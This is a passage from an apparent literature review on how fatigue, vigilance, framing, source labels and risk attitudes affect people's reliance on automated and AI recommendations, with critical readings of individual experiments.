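The mediocre adviser's error was only slightly higher than the tired students' own (55% compared with about 52%), so giving its advice a weight near 0.5, the usual rule of thumb, would have been sensible. The tired students gave it more weight than the rested students did, but still only 0.34. The extra weight brought no visible gain. The tired students' error fell by less than the rested students' did, although that difference could be chance.

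The measure may also exaggerate the effect, because this version of the weight of advice counts even a move away from the advice as partly following it. Sleep loss probably makes guesses less consistent, which could explain part of the rise in weight with the mediocre adviser, where accuracy did not improve. Inconsistency does not explain the results with the good adviser well, because random changes would not have halved the tired students' errors.

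### Why the two experiments disagree

Sleep loss may have made the students in both experiments less confident in their own judgement. Those with graphs could check them, but those guessing how far Dublin is from Helsinki had only another person's guess to consult. Lower self-confidence could therefore lead to more checking in one task and more advice-taking in the other. Häusser and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence fell along with their performance when they lost sleep, but neither team measured confidence.

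This seems the best available explanation, though neither experiment tested it. A direct test would keep all participants awake, give them the same aid and let only half of them open the evidence.

The warning explains less than one might expect. The life-support students were warned that the aid could be wrong, but the flight-distance students also knew that one of their advisers was mediocre. Nearly half the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it despite the warning. A warning might still work better on tired people than on rested ones, for example if tired people cling to instructions when they distrust themselves, but we cannot tell because the experiment had no group that received no warning.

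We also cannot tell how much it mattered that one adviser was a machine and the others were people. Häusser and colleagues argue that sleep loss weakens self-control and makes people more open to social influence, which a diagnosis program might not exert. But the social pressure in their experiment was slight, because the advisers were absent strangers whose estimates appeared as numbers on a screen. The researchers expected an adviser in the room to have a larger effect. Repeating the flight-distance task with the same numbers labelled as an algorithm's would help settle the question.

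A more serious worry is that the difference could be due to chance. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, and only eight students followed it, seven by day and one at night. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time if sleep loss made no difference. With one more follower at night, or one fewer by day, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

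The order of sessions adds to the doubt, because everyone who met the error at night had first used the aid by day, and vice versa. Students who first used the aid while exhausted might have formed different habits. The increase in checking is more reliable evidence than the seven-to-one split because it compares each of the 32 students with themselves.

### A day and a night of sonar images

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 36 active-duty military personnel who searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects, a task they were trained for. An aid circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. They also rated their confidence in each detection.

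Participants did the task at 7 am, 6 pm, 12:30 am and 7 am the next day, without sleeping in between. Each participant worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions, so the first two columns below come from different halves of the group.

| With the aid | 7 am | 6 pm | 12:30 am | 7 am next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to finish | 112 | 94 | 84 | 73 |
| Main targets found | 81.1% | 77.7% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
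| Wrong cues accepted | 30.9% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Accuracy of confidence | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Smith and colleagues combined the first two sessions into a rested baseline and compared the later ones with it. Detection held steady, although average sleepiness doubled to about 8 on the nine-point Karolinska scale by the last session. The accuracy of participants' confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.70, mainly because they became surer of their false detections. This measure is roughly the chance that someone felt surer about a correct detection than about a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average trust in the aid fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale.

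The result for wrong cues was inconclusive. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, was 1.01, so the data favoured neither and do not show that fatigue had no effect. The rejection rate for correct cues stayed near 20%, and those data favoured no change by a factor of almost ten.

Practice complicates all of these comparisons because the session in which participants had been awake longest necessarily came last. Participants felt no sleepier at 6 pm than at 7 am, but most of the fall in their acceptance of wrong cues and in the accuracy of their confidence had already happened by then. The two halves of the group may have differed, but the pattern suggests that practice caused at least some of the changes that the researchers attributed to fatigue.

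The fall in trust could also be due to the aid's false alarms rather than fatigue, since participants had seen hours of them by the last session. Smith and colleagues thought fatigue was more likely, partly because participants did not report feeling more familiar with the aid. But participants could have learned that the aid makes mistakes without feeling more familiar with it.

Practice could also have hidden some harm from fatigue. If practice alone would have cut the acceptance of wrong cues to 15% by the last morning, and fatigue pushed it back up to 23%, the results would look just as flat. A comparison group doing four sessions while rested would have shown how much people improve without losing sleep, but these specialists were available only during a short training period.

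Nobody worked at night without the aid, so the steady detection is not evidence that the aid protected tired people. In earlier research by the same team, trained personnel kept up their performance through a similar night without an aid.

### What happens over a long watch

People can also tire without losing any sleep. The longer they watch for occasional signals, the less reliably they notice them, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the study of this decline to Norman Mackworth, who published the first major laboratory experiments in 1948. Mackworth found a clear decline after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay special attention made no difference.

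People could miss more signals because their sensitivity falls or because their criterion becomes stricter. Early researchers mostly found a stricter criterion. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity also fell in a wide range of tasks. Klein and Feltmate describe a recent challenge to that conclusion. Someone who daydreams through part of a watch reports no signals, real or false, during that time, which can look like both a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity.

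Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that the cause of the vigilance decrement is still in dispute. According to overload theories, watching is hard work that drains a limited mental resource, while underload theories attribute the decrement to boredom, which makes the mind wander. The cause matters when designing a reviewer's job, because an overloaded reviewer needs less to do, while a bored one may need more. The benefit of feedback is hard to explain if a resource has been drained, according to *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, because it is unclear why being told one's score should replenish it.

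The vigilance decrement can occur without an automated aid, whereas complacency develops because an aid has a good record. The two are hard to separate in practice. If recommendations take effect unless the reviewer objects, a lapse of attention looks like over-reliance, because she accepts everything by doing nothing. The same lapse leads her to reject everything if recommendations expire without her approval.

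### Two hours of watching drones

In an experiment reported in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019), 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The workload was deliberately light so that monotony would tire them. In the harder of their two main tasks, they had 20 seconds to check whether an aid had marked enemy tanks or similar-looking friendly ones. The aid was right 60% of the time for half the students and 87% of the time for the others.

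The researchers predicted that people would rely on the aid more as they tired, to save effort. On the tank task, students instead agreed with the aid less as time went on, especially with the unreliable aid. On the easier task, counting symbols on a map, there was no clear trend. The researchers suggested that judging the aid's advice had become extra work that tired students stopped doing.

That would match the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, in which confident people accepted less of an aid's advice as the experiment went on. But the students in the drone experiment may also have been learning how often the aid was wrong, which would explain why agreement fell most with the unreliable aid. They did not get better at the task in the meantime. Their accuracy with the unreliable aid dropped below its starting level for about an hour, then recovered in the last 15 minutes,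 when they could see the drones nearing the end of their routes.

Another reason to doubt that fatigue caused the fall in agreement is that students who said they felt less engaged, a state that includes tiredness, relied on the aid about as much as the others.

### Whether long experiments create over-reliance

Many experiments on AI advice are long and dull. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues listed studies that had found over-reliance after asking people to make 20 to 50 decisions in a row. They wondered whether the participants had simply stopped caring.

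Researchers gave 47 people 50 short biographies and asked them to choose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography. Exactly one prediction in every five was wrong, so the researchers could track over-reliance through the series. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did ten sets of five on their phones, at least an hour apart.

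In the single sitting, acceptance of wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first set to 60% in the last, according to the researchers' fitted line. Time per biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. On the fitted line, with the same people and the same AI, over-reliance would be 48% in an experiment that stopped after ten biographies and 53% in one that ran to 50. This modest gap is one more reason to be careful when comparing percentages between studies.

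Short sessions made no clear difference, although they should have prevented the rise if tiredness caused it. Participants' overall scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. During the short sessions, acceptance of wrong predictions rose among people who also saw an explanation of each prediction and fell slightly among those who didn't, but each of these subgroups had only about a dozen members. Many participants also found ten separate sessions annoying, so the short sessions may have wearied them in a different way.

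Growing trust could produce the same trend, since people have some reason to read less closely when an AI is right four times in five. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the question was still open, which seems right for a study of this size.

| Task | Could people check the advice? | What the researchers compared | Change in reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-support faults | Yes, by opening readings | A night session and a day session, in balanced order | More checking, and fewer people followed a wrong diagnosis |
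| Flight distances | No | People kept awake and people who slept | More weight given to advice |
| Sonar images | Partly, by inspecting the image | Successive sessions over 24 hours | No clear change in accepting wrong cues |
| Drone images | Yes, within 20 seconds | Successive quarter-hours over two hours | Less agreement on the harder task |
| Short biographies | Yes, by reading the text | Successive sets of five | More wrong predictions accepted in most groups |

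Being able to check is not enough, since participants in the biography experiment had the evidence in front of them and still read it more and more quickly. The life-support students had trained for hours, received €150 and been told to check, so they probably cared more about getting it right than people reading biographies for a €10 voucher. They also knew they had been up all night, whereas someone on her fortieth biography may not notice that her attention has slipped, and so has no reason to compensate.

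### Detecting a tired reviewer

In a survey of 1,488 Americans, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) found that workers who oversee AI report mental fatigue (*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that software monitor reviewers for signs of fatigue, such as shorter reviews with unchanged approval rates, or declining disagreement with the AI. The paper also suggests moving people between assisted and unassisted work, and sharing long tasks so that no one has to do all the reviewing.

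These proposals are sensible, but the experiments suggest that the warning signs would often be misleading. The sonar specialists got much faster while finding just as many targets, so a monitor based only on speed would have flagged people who were mostly improving. It would have missed the life-support students, who took longer at night. The drone students disagreed with their aid more as time went on, so a monitor that flagged only falling disagreement would have missed them too.

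Rotation may also have a drawback, because the students who lost the more automated aid at the end of a night session were slow to take over by hand. Tired people may be able to return safely to unassisted work only if they have kept in practice.

A more direct test would be to mix in some recommendations known to be wrong and some known to be right, and see whether the reviewer can still tell them apart at the end of a shift. Managers would have to catch the planted errors before they did any harm. They would also need to plant many errors, because one wrong diagnosis per person, as in the life-support experiment, is very little evidence about any individual.

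## Experiments on how the recommendation and the task are framed

Reviewers show a true framing effect if they respond differently to two descriptions that contain the same information, such as an aid's accuracy and its error rate.

Many experiments on framing also change the information people receive. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw a description of an AI's values before writing with its help relied on it 20.1% less, on average, than people who did not. This may have been sensible, because they had learned something about the AI from the description. A true framing effect is harder to justify, because people respond differently to the same evidence when only the wording changes.

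### Rewards and penalties

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, ran several experiments where people could delegate a decision to a human assistant or an AI. The experiments compared paying people for good decisions with giving them money at the start and taking some back for bad ones. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even with evidence that the AI was better at the task. When poor performance cost them money, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The result held for tasks of different complexity and for incentives of different sizes. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute the difference to situation awareness, which was higher when people faced losses.

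Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, expected a similar result and got the opposite. They had 200 students in Germany do a tedious coding task. Half earned €5, paid as a banknote, and then faced an investment decision that could cost them €3. The other half earned €2 and could gain €3, so every student finished with either €2 or €5. The chance of finishing with €5 was 70% for those who chose an investment algorithm and 60% for those who chose a human expert.

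Of the 100 students facing a loss, 23 chose the human expert, compared with 9 of the 100 who could make a gain. A gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the framing made no difference.

Prospect theory's value function cannot explain the gap. The stake was €3 whichever adviser a student chose, and the algorithm offered better odds, so a student who cared only about the money should have chosen the algorithm however much she disliked losing. Bizer and colleagues suggest instead that a possible loss made the decision feel more serious, and that people avoid algorithms when a decision feels serious.

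The conflict may come from differences in how people learned that the AI was better. Bizer and colleagues told students the odds, so paying closer attention could not reveal much more. If losses help by making people more attentive, they should help most when people have to notice the AI's advantage for themselves.

The groups also started from opposite preferences. With gains at stake, Bockstedt and Buckman's participants mostly favoured the human, while 91% of Bizer's students chose the algorithm. The prospect of a loss moved choices closer to an even split in both studies, so it may weaken whatever preference people already have, though neither team tested this.

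According to Bizer and colleagues, Lin and others (2023) found in a third experiment that whether people faced gains or losses affected their trust in a human's recommendations but not in a computer's. With such mixed results, an employer would have little basis for predicting whether replacing bonuses with penalties would encourage people to use an aid.

### Grave and trivial consequences

The scenario in which a choice is presented can affect what people choose, even when the odds and the pay stay the same. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 students to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide its service. Each student saw one of six services. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and a success earned the student €4.

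| Service | Average seriousness, 0 to 10 | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 50.7% across these three |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.87 | |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 70.8% across these three |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | |

People chose the algorithm less often when the decision was grave, although the researchers had predicted that they would think harder about such decisions and so choose it more often. Choosing the experts reduced their earnings by an average of €0.40, because the algorithm was ten percentage points more likely to earn them €4.

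The stated odds were identical, but the students may not have found them equally believable. A 70% success rate is easier to accept for a weather program than for a driverless car, particularly in November 2020, when the experiment took place. Some students may have ignored the stated odds and answered as they would in real life. The story would then have given them information about the odds, so the result would not be a pure framing effect.

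Filiz and colleagues checked for other explanations by dividing the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Only the division by seriousness gave a significant difference at the 5% level (p = 0.014). But a division by how widely people already use algorithms for each service came close (p = 0.056), and with so few students the data can't clearly separate the two explanations. A better test would keep the service the same and vary what is at stake, for example by comparing a scan for a sprained knee with a scan for a brain tumour.

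Bizer and colleagues ran their experiment at the same university with the same success rates, but only 16% of their students chose the human, compared with 39% here. The later students were choosing an investment adviser and took part in 2024, when many people had already used ChatGPT. Either difference could have affected their choice more than whether the payoff was a gain or a loss.

### Positive and negative wording

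These experiments changed the payoff or the story, and people chose an adviser before receiving any advice. Other researchers have reworded the recommendation itself.

In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked 749 online workers to decide which graduates to invite to a job interview. The workers saw each candidate's grades and experience along with an AI's prediction. Some saw predictions such as "80% probability of success", while others saw the same prediction as "20% probability of failure". A comparison group saw both figures in a table.

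The wording made no significant difference. Agreement with the AI differed by about one percentage point between the comparison group and each of the others, and the results make an effect of more than about four points unlikely. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other details about each candidate drew attention away from the wording. About half of the workers failed at least one of two attention checks, but the results were similar among those who passed both.

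The framing could still have affected workers' decisions without changing the agreement rate. Suppose the word "failure" put workers off candidates in general, so that they invited one fewer strong candidate and one fewer weak one. They would then disagree with the AI about the strong candidate and agree with it about the weak one, so the agreement rate would stay the same. The number of invitations would have shown whether this happened.

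*The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025) found that wording affected how often students followed advice. In the first of two experiments, 38 students repeatedly chose between a green card and a blue card, one of which would win. A computer program supplied the advice, but the students knew only that it came from an adviser who was right more than half the time. The positive wording was "Choose the green card; you will receive a reward". The negative wording recommended the same card by warning against the other: "Choose the blue card; you will incur a loss".

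Students followed 78% of the positively worded advice and 70% of the negatively worded advice. Their accuracy was 57% and 54%, which was not a significant difference. The adviser was right 60% of the time. If that was true for both wordings, these averages imply that students followed about 79% of right advice and 76% of wrong advice when the wording was positive, and 70% of each when it was negative. The positive wording therefore made students more willing to accept advice, but they could barely tell right advice from wrong under either wording.

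In the second experiment, students could either win money or lose it, but not both. The abstract gives 74 students, but the methods section describes only 39. When they could win money, they followed positive advice more often than negative advice, by 13.6 percentage points. When they could lose money, there was almost no difference. The researchers attribute this to the fit between message and task, on the theory that people trying to avoid losses respond better to warnings.

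The sentences also differed in how hard they were to read. When money could be won, the positive sentence named the right card, while the negative one named the wrong card and also contained a "not" ("you will not receive a reward"). When money could be lost, the negative sentence still named the wrong card, but the "not" was in the positive one ("you will not incur loss"). Reading difficulty alone would predict a large gap when money could be won and a small one when it could be lost, which matches the results. Students had six seconds to read the advice and choose, and some may have picked the blue card after reading only "Choose the blue card".

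Three ways of wording recommendations had broadly similar effects in a larger test in a real setting. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which job seekers received recommendations such as broadening their search to other sectors. One version gave the advice directly, another referred to what similar job seekers did, and a third warned of biases that can distort a job search.

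*First Impressions* (2026) found that negative AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers more than positive ones, and that summaries had the most influence when shoppers saw them before the reviews. But negative and positive summaries contain different information about the product, so the first finding is not evidence that people react differently to the same facts.

### Recommendations that look like losses

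A recommendation can seem like a loss because of the action it proposes. *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, by Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 363 business students played hosts on a site like Airbnb. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes the design. The students knew that similar homes had rented for $110 to $170 a night, and they set a first price. A human or AI adviser then told them to lower or raise it, and they could ask for an explanation before deciding.

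Every recommendation, including the price cuts, would have increased the student's expected income. For example, a host who asks for $150 and has a 60% chance of a booking would earn $90 on average. If she cuts the price to $120 and her chance rises to 85%, she would earn $102 on average. But the $30 cut is certain and easy to see, while the benefit is only a better chance of a booking.

Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower the price than advice to raise it. The difference was smaller when the adviser was an AI. Only about half asked for an explanation, and fewer did so when the adviser was an AI. Explanations had little effect on what students did.

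The experiment compared advice to cut a price with advice to raise one, which are different recommendations rather than two descriptions of the same one. A host who doubts the forecast might also reasonably dislike a price cut, because the lower price is certain and the extra bookings are not. To isolate the effect of framing, the researchers could have recommended the same cut to every host, describing it to half as $30 less per night and to the other half as $12 more in expected income.

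All the advice was good, so the reluctance to lower prices was under-reliance. The same reluctance would protect a host from an aid that wrongly recommended price cuts.

### Instructions and flags

An aid can tell people what to do, or it can report what it has found and leave the decision to them. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared the two using an aid that was sometimes biased.

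In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

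One group had no aid. The others saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some received the output as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence") when the model suggested calling the police, and nothing when it suggested medical help.

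Participants showed no significant bias without the aid. When they received the biased model's instructions, both clinicians and non-experts were more likely to send the police to African-American and Muslim men. When they received its flags instead, their decisions again showed no significant bias.

Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion to call the police affected the decision, using odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. If 30% of people would call the police without the suggestion, an odds ratio of 2.8 would raise that to about 55%, and one of 1.57 would raise it to about 40%.

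| Effect of a suggestion to call the police (odds ratio) | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Among non-experts, flags had no significant effect, whichever model produced them. Flags protected people from the biased model by leading them to largely ignore it, and would lead people to largely ignore a good model too.

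The clinicians' results are more encouraging. They followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's, so they seem to have been better at telling good flags from bad ones, though the evidence is thin. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that a difference as large as the one between 1.57 and 0.87 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Adam and colleagues also point out that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, so clinicians may have ignored it because it seemed alarmist. That would still be useful, but they could do it without noticing which flags were wrong.

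The two formats differed in content as well as tone. The instruction group saw advice on every call, while the flag group saw nothing when the model detected no risk, and a missing flag is easy to overlook. The flag also left people to decide whether a risk of violence justified calling the police. *Owning Decisions* argues that even purely descriptive systems do not give neutral information. For example, a system that flags violence but not the danger of a police encounter influences which risk the reader thinks about.

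### "Look here" and "do this" in chess

A flag can also work by making people think harder. In a 2025 working paper, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as critical. They also played games without help.

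Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Showing players the best move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the next moves. Telling them only that a moment was critical improved the immediate move less, but led to better play afterwards. Expert players got over 70% as much benefit from these alerts as from being shown the move, while weaker players got less.

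The researchers call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect. They argue that receiving an answer interrupts players' thinking and reduces their effort, leaving them less prepared for what comes next.

Another possibility is that the best move leads to a position the player doesn't understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) points out that recommending a strong program's move assumes that the player will continue perfectly. A sacrifice that works for a grandmaster may only lose a piece for an amateur who doesn't know how to follow it up. The decline could then occur even if the player thought as hard as ever. Researchers could test this by giving the same positions to players who had received no advice and comparing the two groups' next few moves.

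If the problem is reduced effort, the aid should give answers less often, but if the problem is unfamiliar positions, it could recommend a slightly weaker move that the player knows how to follow up.

The alert also contained less information than the recommended move, so this was not a true framing effect. Because the AI's moves were extremely accurate, players had almost no bad advice to reject. Alerts can direct attention to the wrong moment, although they cannot lead someone to copy a bad move.

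### The same advice under different names

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but half the participants believed they came from an AI and half believed they came from an experienced radiologist.

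The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Among the other doctors, it had no significant effect on ratings or accuracy. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whatever its supposed source. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice.

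The radiologists' stated dislike of AI therefore had little visible effect on what they did. Each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer how much people rely on AI from how they rate it.

Many studies of labels collected only ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they believed a human had written it without AI. These differences were small, at a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found a larger effect, of almost half a standard deviation, when AI-written advice was labelled as an expert's rather than left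 unlabelled.

Labels can change behaviour too. In a trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, advice had a significant effect only when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Those players had little to go on except a hunch about their partner, whereas the doctors could look at an X-ray. A label may matter more when people cannot judge the advice by its content.

Whether a response to a label is reasonable depends on what people know about the source. If AI systems are more accurate than human advisers at some task, the label is evidence that people should give some weight. In an experiment, the label is misleading because the researchers have made the advice the same under every label.

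An aid's manner can also affect how people judge it. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, discuss an experiment by Zhang and others in which people rated a medical aid as clearer and more trustworthy when it adapted its explanations to their emotions, although its predictions were the same as the basic version's. Sorin and Klang note that a sympathetic explanation could make wrong advice harder to reject, and that the experiment did not test this.

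### Which changes helped people reject bad advice

Most of these experiments could not show whether a change in framing helped people tell right advice from wrong, because people either chose an adviser without seeing any advice or received only good advice.

| | What changed | Same information? | Effect on acceptance | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bockstedt and Buckman | Rewards or penalties | Yes | Penalties removed the preference for human help | Not tested |
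| Bizer and colleagues | Possible gain or loss | Yes | Fewer chose the algorithm when facing a loss | Not tested |
| Filiz and colleagues | Story around the choice | Same odds, different service | Fewer chose the algorithm for grave tasks | Not tested |
| Sánchez Olszewski | "Success" or "failure" | Yes | No clear change in agreement | Not reported |
| *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* | Card to choose or card to avoid | Yes, but one wording was harder to read | More following of positive advice in the first experiment | Close to none under either wording |
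| Jenkin and colleagues | Advice to lower or raise a price | No | Less acceptance of price cuts | Not tested, as all advice was good |
| Adam and colleagues | Instruction or flag | Not quite | Flags had less influence | Possibly better among clinicians |
| Poulidis and colleagues | Best move or alert | No | Not comparable | Not tested, as the advice was very accurate |
| Gaube and colleagues | Human or AI label | No, the label names a source | No clear change in diagnoses | No clear change |

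Of the groups here, only the clinicians who saw flags showed any sign of improved discrimination, and they had their own expertise to draw on. This fits the chess result, in which experts used alerts much better than weaker players did. A flag leaves the reviewer to work out the answer, so it should help most when the reviewer is able to do that.

### When the question is framed

The wording of a question can also change what a language model recommends, before the reviewer sees the recommendation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on 6,644 sets of questions about high-stakes decisions. Each set described the same probabilities neutrally, as gains, and as losses. In 32% of the sets, the model gave different recommendations (yes, no or uncertain) for the gain and loss wordings. Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than between yes and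 no. All seven models also rated the risk higher, on average, when the question described losses.

Putting the probabilities into a standard form before the model answered reduced such changes from 34% to 7% in a matched comparison. Without a step like this, two doctors could describe the same patient to the same model, one in terms of survival and the other in terms of death, and receive different advice. If both followed the advice they received, their decisions would differ even though they relied on the model equally. Researchers who let participants write their own questions therefore need to record the advice each participant received as well as their decision.

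## Experiments on risk aversion and attitudes to uncertainty

Reviewers differ in how much risk they accept, however a recommendation is worded. Some experiments suggest that cautious people distrust algorithms, others suggest that they welcome them as a safeguard, and some have found no link between caution and attitudes to algorithms. The findings differ partly because the usual measures of caution often give conflicting results.

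### How researchers measure risk attitude

One way to measure risk aversion is to offer people choices between lotteries. A researcher might offer a coin toss for $100 or nothing against a guaranteed amount that rises in steps from $10 to $90. The smaller the guaranteed amount someone will accept, the more risk-averse they are. In another task, people earn money each time they pump up an on-screen balloon, and lose it if the balloon bursts. Other researchers ask people to rate their own willingness to take risks, or to report how often they do risky things.

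These measures rank people in different orders, though they should roughly agree. In *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*, scores on two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.69 with each other, but a choice between gambles had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 with them. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty* cites a standard that two measures of the same thing should have a correlation of at least 0.5. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found low agreement in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covered 358 measures and data from 579,114 people. Self-ratings were more stable over time than choices in tasks.

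Noise explains some of the low correlation between lottery tasks and questionnaires. If people's scores on a lottery task had a correlation of 0.4 with their scores a week later, and the figure for a questionnaire were 0.8, the two measures would have a correlation of only √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.57, even if they measured exactly the same trait. The observed correlation of 0.09 is much lower, so they probably measure partly different things. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* suggests that people answer questionnaires from their experience of real risks, whereas their choices in tasks depend on how the task presents the options. It cites a study in which 88% of people switched between risk-averse and risk-seeking at least once across six methods.

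A questionnaire could show a link between caution and reliance that a lottery task would miss. Neither measure necessarily captures *ambiguity aversion*, which is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg (1961), people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture. Similarly, the odds that an algorithm is right are better known if it has a long published record than if it is new.

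### Which option seems riskier

How risk aversion affects reliance depends on which option a person thinks is less variable. Cautious investors with the same score on a risk questionnaire could therefore make different choices. One who considers algorithms steady and fund managers erratic should follow the algorithm, while another who fears that an unfamiliar program could fail badly should go to the manager. A third may trust only her own judgement and ignore both.

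In 2020, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti argued that people can be cautious with money and still take chances with the accuracy of a forecast. They proposed that people have *diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error*, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before.

Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4, while a human's are off by 0 or 10 with equal chance. The human has the larger average error, 5 against 4. Which forecaster a person prefers depends on how bad errors of different sizes feel:

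| How bad an error feels | Algorithm | Human | Preferred forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 4 | 5 | Algorithm |
| In proportion to its square root | 2 | 1.58 | Human |
| In proportion to its square | 16 | 50 | Algorithm |

With square roots, an error of 10 feels only 1.6 times as bad as an error of 4, so the even chance of a perfect forecast is worth the risk. People would prefer the human only if the curve is fairly strong. If the bad feeling is the error raised to some power, that power must be below about 0.76. At 0.88, the power Tversky and Kahneman estimated for money, people would still prefer the algorithm.

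### The appeal of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti tested their idea in nine studies with 4,820 people. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes several of the designs. In one, people chose between forecasting models with the same average performance and expected earnings. They paid more to upgrade to a model that was more likely to be perfect. In others, people chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. The researchers made the outcomes harder to predict for some participants. People chose their own predictions more often when outcomes were less predictable, even if they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. They thought their own predictions had a better chance of being exactly right.

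*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports an experiment similar to the worked example. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 501 people chose whether to base their bonus on their own prediction or a model's. The bonus was $1, less $0.10 for each unit of error. For half of them, the model was always off by 1. For the others, it was off by 0 or 2 with equal chance. The model that was always off by 1 was used by 36% of the people offered it, compared with 51% for the model that was sometimes perfect.

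Both models earned an average of $0.90. Someone who was cautious about money should have preferred the first model, which paid a certain $0.90 rather than either $1 or $0.80. The result therefore contradicts ordinary risk aversion, though few people are very cautious about ten cents. Both models also predicted much better than the participants, whose practice predictions were off by 1.77 on average. People may suspect that a model that is never right leaves something out, and so think they can beat it. That would produce the same result even if people's dislike of an error grew in direct proportion to its size.

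Other experiments by Dietvorst measured the curve more directly. People imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated how happy they would be with their performance on a nine-point scale. An error of one petal lowered ratings by 2.30 points compared with a perfect prediction, and each further petal lowered them by at most 0.95.

When 504 people chose between a model that was always off by 1 and one that was perfect in two rounds out of ten but off by 4 or 8 in the rest, 92% chose the first. Expected earnings were again equal. So people will give up some average accuracy for a chance of being exactly right, but only a limited amount.

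In a representative survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* found no relation between people's risk preference and how many errors they would accept from an algorithm, and no sign of diminishing sensitivity to errors. These results differ from Dietvorst's, but the survey asked about the number of wrong decisions, whereas Dietvorst studied how far off a numerical forecast was. A decision to refuse someone a loan is either right or wrong, with no degrees of error. Diminishing sensitivity may therefore matter for forecasts of sales or temperatures but have little effect on how people review yes-or-no recommendations.

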